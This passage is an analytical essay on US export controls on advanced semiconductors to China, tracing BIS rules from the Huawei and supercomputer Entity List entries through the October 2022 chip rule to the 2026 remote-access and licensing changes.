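In November 2026 BIS closed the transistor-count routes to the customers it was most worried about. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) said the change would give the government "critical oversight" of companies seeking to use advanced factories in third countries. A foundry or packager can no longer rely on a transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explained that the same restriction applies to designers based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces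 small enough to stay under the transistor limit. According to the Korean report, Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms could suffer, because small designers without BIS approval had been the main users of these routes.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the narrower options affect only designers that are neither approved nor authorized. That exception does not help Chinese companies, because BIS's list of approved designers includes none from mainland China and a company with a Chinese parent cannot be authorized. A Shanghai designer could previously have a 20-billion-transistor chip made and packaged at TSMC without a licence, but it now needs one, even if it orders through a Singapore subsidiary.

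*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence. Affected Chinese designers may generally use only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC now checks customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. One source said that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect on 19 November, more than two years after TechInsights found the die in the Ascend.

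### SMIC as a replacement

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds. TechInsights found that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made the phone's Kirin 9000S processor on a 7-nanometre process. Many people in Washington were surprised that SMIC could make such chips in commercial quantities. But the process was a generation older than the 5-nanometre one TSMC had used for Huawei's previous flagship processor in 2020, before Huawei lost access to it, and TSMC had since moved on to 3 nanometres.

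SMIC also relied on American and Dutch machines to make the Kirin 9000S, so footnote 1 covered the chip and SMIC needed a licence to supply it to Huawei. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told a House committee in March 2024 that SMIC had "potentially" broken American law. SMIC had less to fear from the rule than TSMC did, because BIS had already put it on the Entity List in December 2020, the Chinese government wanted it to succeed, and the machines were already in its factories. The Kirin 9000S therefore shows that an American rule could not control a Chinese foundry that already had the equipment, not that China could make advanced chips without that equipment.

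SMIC has improved its manufacturing since then, but slowly. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9030, on an improved process that was still less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre process from 2020.

Supply is the more pressing problem in AI chips. American officials estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Its reported plan for 2026 was about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company brought forward the training version of its upcoming Ascend 960 by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributed article on TMTPost, estimates that Huawei already takes 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity and describes fifteen Chinese AI chip companies competing for the same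 production lines.

The figures on performance are rougher estimates from a trade site, not results of controlled tests. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, puts the 910C at 60 to 70 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, when running language models. The 910C has about one-seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's newer B300 in low-precision arithmetic, which developers use to run models at lower cost. Modest errors in these estimates would not close the gap.

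### Delay or self-reliance

Xiaomi's progress gives some idea of what Huawei lost. Xiaomi, another Chinese phone maker, was not on the Entity List and could still use TSMC. In 2025 it launched a phone processor that it had designed itself and that TSMC made on a 3-nanometre process. HiSilicon was a far more experienced designer and would very probably have had such a chip earlier if it could still have used TSMC. Instead, its best phone chip at the end of 2025 was made on a less advanced process than the one it used in 2020. On this evidence, losing TSMC set Huawei's phone chips back by at least five years.

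The delay in AI chips is harder to measure, because Huawei obtained TSMC-made dies through Sophgo and other restrictions also held SMIC back. Since 2019, the Dutch government had refused to let ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, send them to China. Without those machines, SMIC would have struggled to move past 7 nanometres even if BIS had never written footnote 1. The October 2022 controls would have stopped TSMC from making Huawei's most powerful AI chips anyway. For those chips, the 2020 rule's own effect may have been to stop production two years earlier, depriving Huawei of the experience and customers it could have gained in that time.

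The opposing view is that the rule helped China's chip industry by giving SMIC a demanding customer, which subsidies could not buy. Before 2020 Huawei had little reason to give SMIC its best designs, because TSMC was cheaper and better. Afterwards it had no other choice, and it brought SMIC large orders and many engineers. Huawei's revenue in 2024 was almost the same as in 2019, but its research spending had risen by 36 percent, to 180 billion yuan. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that Huawei and its competitor Cambricon were set to dominate AI servers in China as Nvidia retreated, and Hart expects Huawei to have about 60 percent of the country's AI chip market by the end of 2026.

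Market share is weak evidence of technical success when American controls and Beijing's pressure on buyers keep the strongest competitor out. China's push for self-reliance also began before the controls on Huawei. Beijing created its national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei set up an investment arm to back Chinese chip suppliers in April 2019, a month before it was added to the Entity List. Chinese companies had already seen the danger of depending on American parts when the United States issued its 2018 order against ZTE.

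The rule probably sped up SMIC's work on advanced chips, because it redirected Huawei's orders and engineers. But SMIC has so far not supplied Huawei with chips as good or as plentiful as those Huawei could have bought from TSMC. The evidence up to 2026 therefore favors the view that the rule delayed Huawei, especially in phones. That delay would look less impressive if SMIC overcame its production limits and began to compete with TSMC abroad, because the rule would then have helped create a competitor.

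## The supercomputer listings and the October 2022 chip rule

Huawei's processors went mainly into phones and network equipment. American officials had a different concern about China's supercomputers, because weapons designers can use very fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight. BIS listed several Chinese supercomputer institutions in 2015, four years before Huawei, and later cited those listings when it explained its October 2022 controls on AI chips.

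### Weapons research and the early listings

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. According to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which the U.S. government believed served "nuclear explosive activities". Suppliers needed a licence to send the four institutions any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, but BIS reviewed applications case by case. By June 2019 it reviewed applications for NUDT with a presumption of denial.

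In June 2019, BIS added the alias Hunan Guofang Keji University and four more addresses to NUDT's entry after finding that the university had used them to continue procuring goods.

BIS listed five more organisations in the same notice, which the Federal Register (2019) published on 24 June. One was Sugon, a maker of high-performance computers that had publicly acknowledged having military customers. Another was the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff. BIS identified Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the leaders of China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second. The other three were Sugon's majority-owned affiliate Higon and two Chengdu chip companies in which Higon held stakes. BIS reasoned that the ownership of these three created the risk, as with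 Huawei's affiliates, and did not accuse them of military work.

The Chengdu companies were joint ventures with AMD, the American processor designer. In 2016 AMD agreed to license its processor technology to them for $293 million plus royalties. It owned 51 percent of the company that held the technology and 30 percent of the other, Hygon, which designed server chips based on that technology. AMD said that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments beforehand and that no agency had objected. The listing stopped AMD from sending more technology without a licence, but Hygon already had the earlier designs and kept developing processors from them.

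### Phytium and its Taiwanese suppliers

In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed seven more organisations: the chip designer Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics, the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, and the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The bureau said they had acquired American items for activities supporting China's military, its "destabilizing military modernization efforts" or its weapons of mass destruction programmes. It did not specify what each organisation had done.

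Just before the listing, Nakashima and Shih (2021) gave a more detailed account of Phytium in the Washington Post article *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology*, which the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) republished. They reported that Phytium's chips powered a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a laboratory run by a major general. The computer simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

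The laboratory's scientists wrote in 2018 and 2019 that they used Phytium chips, so the military connection is well supported. But they did not discuss hypersonic weapons in their papers, and the claim about missiles relies on former U.S. officials and Western analysts, many of them unnamed. The claim is plausible because the laboratory specialises in aerodynamics and has been on the Entity List since 1999 for contributing to missile proliferation.

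Phytium's history also shows how easily a list of names can omit a new company. The company was founded in August 2014 by a state electronics conglomerate, the Tianjin city government and the Tianjin supercomputing centre, which NUDT ran. BIS listed NUDT and the centre six months later but did not list Phytium for another six years.

None of the supercomputer entries carried footnote 1, so the direct product rule that had cut HiSilicon off from TSMC did not apply to them. TSMC made Phytium's processors in Taiwan, and such chips ordinarily fell outside the EAR, as HiSilicon's had before May 2020. In 2021, TSMC would therefore have needed an American licence to make a server processor for HiSilicon, but not to make the same processor on the same production line for Phytium. The listing did restrict Phytium's access to design software from the American suppliers Cadence and Synopsys.

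Caixin's *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Phytium could keep buying from TSMC. But within about a week TSMC had stopped taking new Phytium orders, though it would complete earlier ones, according to an unnamed source in Feng and Pan's *US-China tech war* (2021). Alchip, the Taiwanese company that finished Phytium's designs and dealt with TSMC on its behalf, also halted production. Phytium had provided about 39 percent of Alchip's revenue in 2020, and Alchip's shares fell 28 percent in four trading sessions, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

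The China Project's *Alibaba’s silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* argued that TSMC had no legal duty to stop making Phytium's chips and did so for political reasons, since the chips might help design weapons for use against Taiwan. Reuters' *Taiwan says its chip firms will adhere to new U.S. rules* (2021) reported that Taiwan's government had publicly said its chip companies would follow the American rules. Washington therefore got more from the listing than the regulations required, but only because TSMC and Alchip were cautious. TSMC continued to make advanced chips for other Chinese designers, including a 5-nanometre server processor for Alibaba.

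### SMIC and the 10-nanometre line

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List in December 2020. It cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian industry to military programmes, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military companies of concern. Suppliers needed a licence to send the listed companies any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, but BIS applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. It reviewed applications for all other items case by case.

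Four months before setting a technology cut-off for SMIC, BIS had refused to put one in the Huawei rule. The SMIC cut-off did less than the one industry had wanted, because it determined how BIS would judge an application, not whether a supplier had to apply. Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported that a Commerce official called it a "forward-looking technology redline". SMIC mostly made older chips at the time, and the official said the company would need American tools to reach 10 nanometres.

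The word "uniquely" narrowed the presumption of denial. An etching machine that can make both 28- and 7-nanometre chips is not uniquely required for the newer ones, so an application to sell it to SMIC would not face that presumption. Dorsey & Whitney (2021), a law firm, also warned that SMIC might already have much of the targeted technology. The listing did not stop SMIC from making a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei in 2023.

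### Russia as the first whole-country case

In February 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the 2020 method to an entire country for the first time. Its *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) set out two new rules. The first covered foreign-made goods for any buyer in Russia if they were on the U.S. control list and came from American technology or software in seven of the list's ten categories. The second covered foreign-made goods, including those too ordinary to be on the control list, for 49 military end users marked with footnote 3 if the goods came from American technology or software in any of the ten categories.

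BIS exempted goods from countries that had committed to similar controls, initially the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This answered much of the objection to American rules that reach abroad, because exporters in those countries faced restrictions on the same trade from their own governments. BIS imposed its October 2022 controls on China without similar commitments from other countries.

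### The October 2022 rule, part by part

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued an interim rule that kept the list of names and added controls that do not depend on it. The table compares each main part of the rule with the closest earlier measure.

| October 2022 control | Closest earlier measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote 4 direct product rule | Footnote 1, for Huawei | Extends nearly the same rule to 28 other Chinese entities |
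| Advanced computing direct product rule | Footnote 1, for Huawei | Covers powerful chips for any buyer in China |
| Supercomputer controls | Supercomputer listings of 2015–2021 | Cover parts for any sufficiently powerful machine in China, whoever owns it |
| Chip factory controls | SMIC's listing | Cover any factory in China that makes sufficiently advanced chips |

All 28 entities given footnote 4 were already on the Entity List. Sixteen came from the supercomputer listings: NUDT and the three centres from 2015, Sugon and the other four from 2019, and Phytium and the other six from 2021. The remaining twelve include AI and surveillance companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. Huawei kept footnote 1, and SMIC received neither footnote.

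Footnote 4 uses the sixteen classification numbers in footnote 1 and adds two for encryption software and technology. It also repeats the August 2020 test of the customer's involvement. TSMC has therefore needed a licence to supply Phytium since October 2022, whatever the chip's speed.

The advanced computing rule covers foreign-made chips that meet a performance threshold and are going to China, either on their own or inside a computer. The threshold originally had two parts. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip, because it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992. Nvidia then sold China the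 A800, which ran at the same speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and BIS dropped the data-exchange test a year later.

The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make. A Chinese company needs a licence to send the design of an advanced chip abroad for manufacture if it created the design with certain software subject to the EAR. BIS justified this by citing past diversion of Chinese-designed chips to military use. The May 2020 rule had also focused on who designed a chip, but it applied only to Huawei's designs.

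BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Five thousand chips of 20 double-precision teraflops each would meet this definition if they fitted into a hall 65 feet long, 64 feet wide and 10 feet high. A foreign supplier that knows its chips are for such a machine in China needs a licence, even if each chip is well below the threshold for advanced chips and BIS does not know of the owner.

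BIS also required a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the supplier knew it was for a Chinese factory making chips past certain limits, such as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. This removed the difficulty with "uniquely required", because even an ordinary pump for such a factory needs a licence. Another provision covers Americans themselves, so an American engineer in Shanghai may need a licence to service a Japanese machine that is not subject to the EAR if the work helps to make advanced chips. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, but considers those for factories of companies from the United States and certain allied countries case by case.

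### How far the rule came from the Huawei case

In its explanation of the rule, BIS links it to supercomputers, citing the 2015, 2019 and 2021 notices and singling out Phytium. BIS argues that conventional controls would not work because many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States. The passage explaining footnote 4 does not mention Huawei, but footnote 4 is clearly based on the Huawei rule, since it appears beside footnote 1 in the regulations and repeats most of its wording.

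The idea that BIS reused the method because it had worked against Huawei is a reasonable inference. Some members of Congress did draw that lesson. In April 2021 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Michael McCaul wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to extend the Huawei rule to all Chinese companies that designed chips at 14 nanometres or below and had them made at leading foundries, according to The China Project. BIS instead chose a limit based on performance, so the letter shows that the idea was circulating but not that BIS followed it. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, cited a different precedent, saying that the controls on Russia had shown how technology restrictions could impose costs on an adversary.

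### The argument for controlling chips and uses

The case for going beyond named companies has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A listed buyer can obtain goods through another name or another company.
2. Military and civilian users share machines and buy the same chips, so a seller cannot reliably tell whom a sale will help.
3. Foreign foundries can supply chips that American companies may not.
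4. A control should therefore follow the chip and its use, wherever the factory is and whoever places the order.

NUDT's purchases under an alias support the premise that a listed buyer can evade controls by using another name. BIS had foreseen this problem. In 2015 it defended listing companies without advance notice partly by arguing that a warning would encourage them to set up aliases and change addresses. Under a China-wide control, a new Chinese name doesn't help because every buyer in the country needs a licence. Such a control is less effective against a front company in a third country or a customer that misstates a chip's performance. The TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend processors show that a chip-based control also depends on what the foundry knows.

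Phytium is good evidence that military and civilian users share chips. Caixin reported that the company delivered 1.5 million processors in 2020, about 80 percent of them to government clients, as local authorities expanded systems for public services. The aerodynamics laboratory used chips from the same 1500 and 2000 series that Phytium described to Alchip as commercial products, and Alchip had a signed agreement that the chips were not for military use. In the 2022 rule, BIS said that military-civil fusion makes it harder to tell which items are for restricted uses.

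The premise about foreign foundries was legally correct, although TSMC dropped Phytium as a customer without being required to. This premise also supports a more limited conclusion than the other two do. BIS could have closed the foundry gap by applying footnote 1 to more companies, and footnote 4 did much the same thing. Aliases and shared use are the reasons for covering buyers that BIS has not named.

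The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also continued to list entities by name. In December 2024, it created a footnote 5 designation with its own direct product rule and applied it to nine of 140 newly listed entities. Named listings remain useful because they can restrict sales of ordinary items to a dangerous customer, which a performance threshold misses.

### Cost and overbreadth

American companies generally argue that export controls reduce their profits and encourage China to buy elsewhere and build its own industry. Sellers lose more when a control covers a chip rather than particular buyers, because they lose a whole national market. In August 2022, when the government first told Nvidia to seek licences for its best AI chips, the company estimated that about $400 million of sales in one quarter were at risk. BIS expected the October rule to add about 1,700 licence applications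 a year.

Analysts who spoke to Nakashima and Shih thought that slowing the Chinese military was worth the lost business. That is reasonable if the controls do slow the military, but the evidence from supercomputing is discouraging. An unnamed source told the trade press that two Chinese-designed supercomputers had reached exascale speed in March 2021, a month before Phytium's listing and six years after NUDT's. Experts told Feng and Pan that the 2021 listings might have little effect on military technology. Supporters of the 2022 rule can reply that these failures occurred under the weaker controls that the rule was meant to fix.

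Supporters of the rule and critics who call it too broad both start from the fact that one machine can forecast the weather and model a warhead, so a control on its parts stops both uses. The supercomputer rule makes no exception for civilian research, and its presumption of denial applies to a university's climate centre as much as to a weapons laboratory. BIS could instead review civilian projects case by case, but it would then have to trust assurances like the one Phytium gave Alchip. The China Project had complained in 2021 that Washington lacked clear principles for deciding which dual-use chips threatened security. The 2022 thresholds gave companies a clearer standard, though a chip's speed is a poor guide to what its buyer will do with it.

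In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on sales of some AI chips to China but still required a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review under strict conditions. According to Gibson Dunn, the change covers chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if they are also commercially available in the United States. The new limit on the processing score is more than four times the 4,800 at which BIS presumed denial in 2022.
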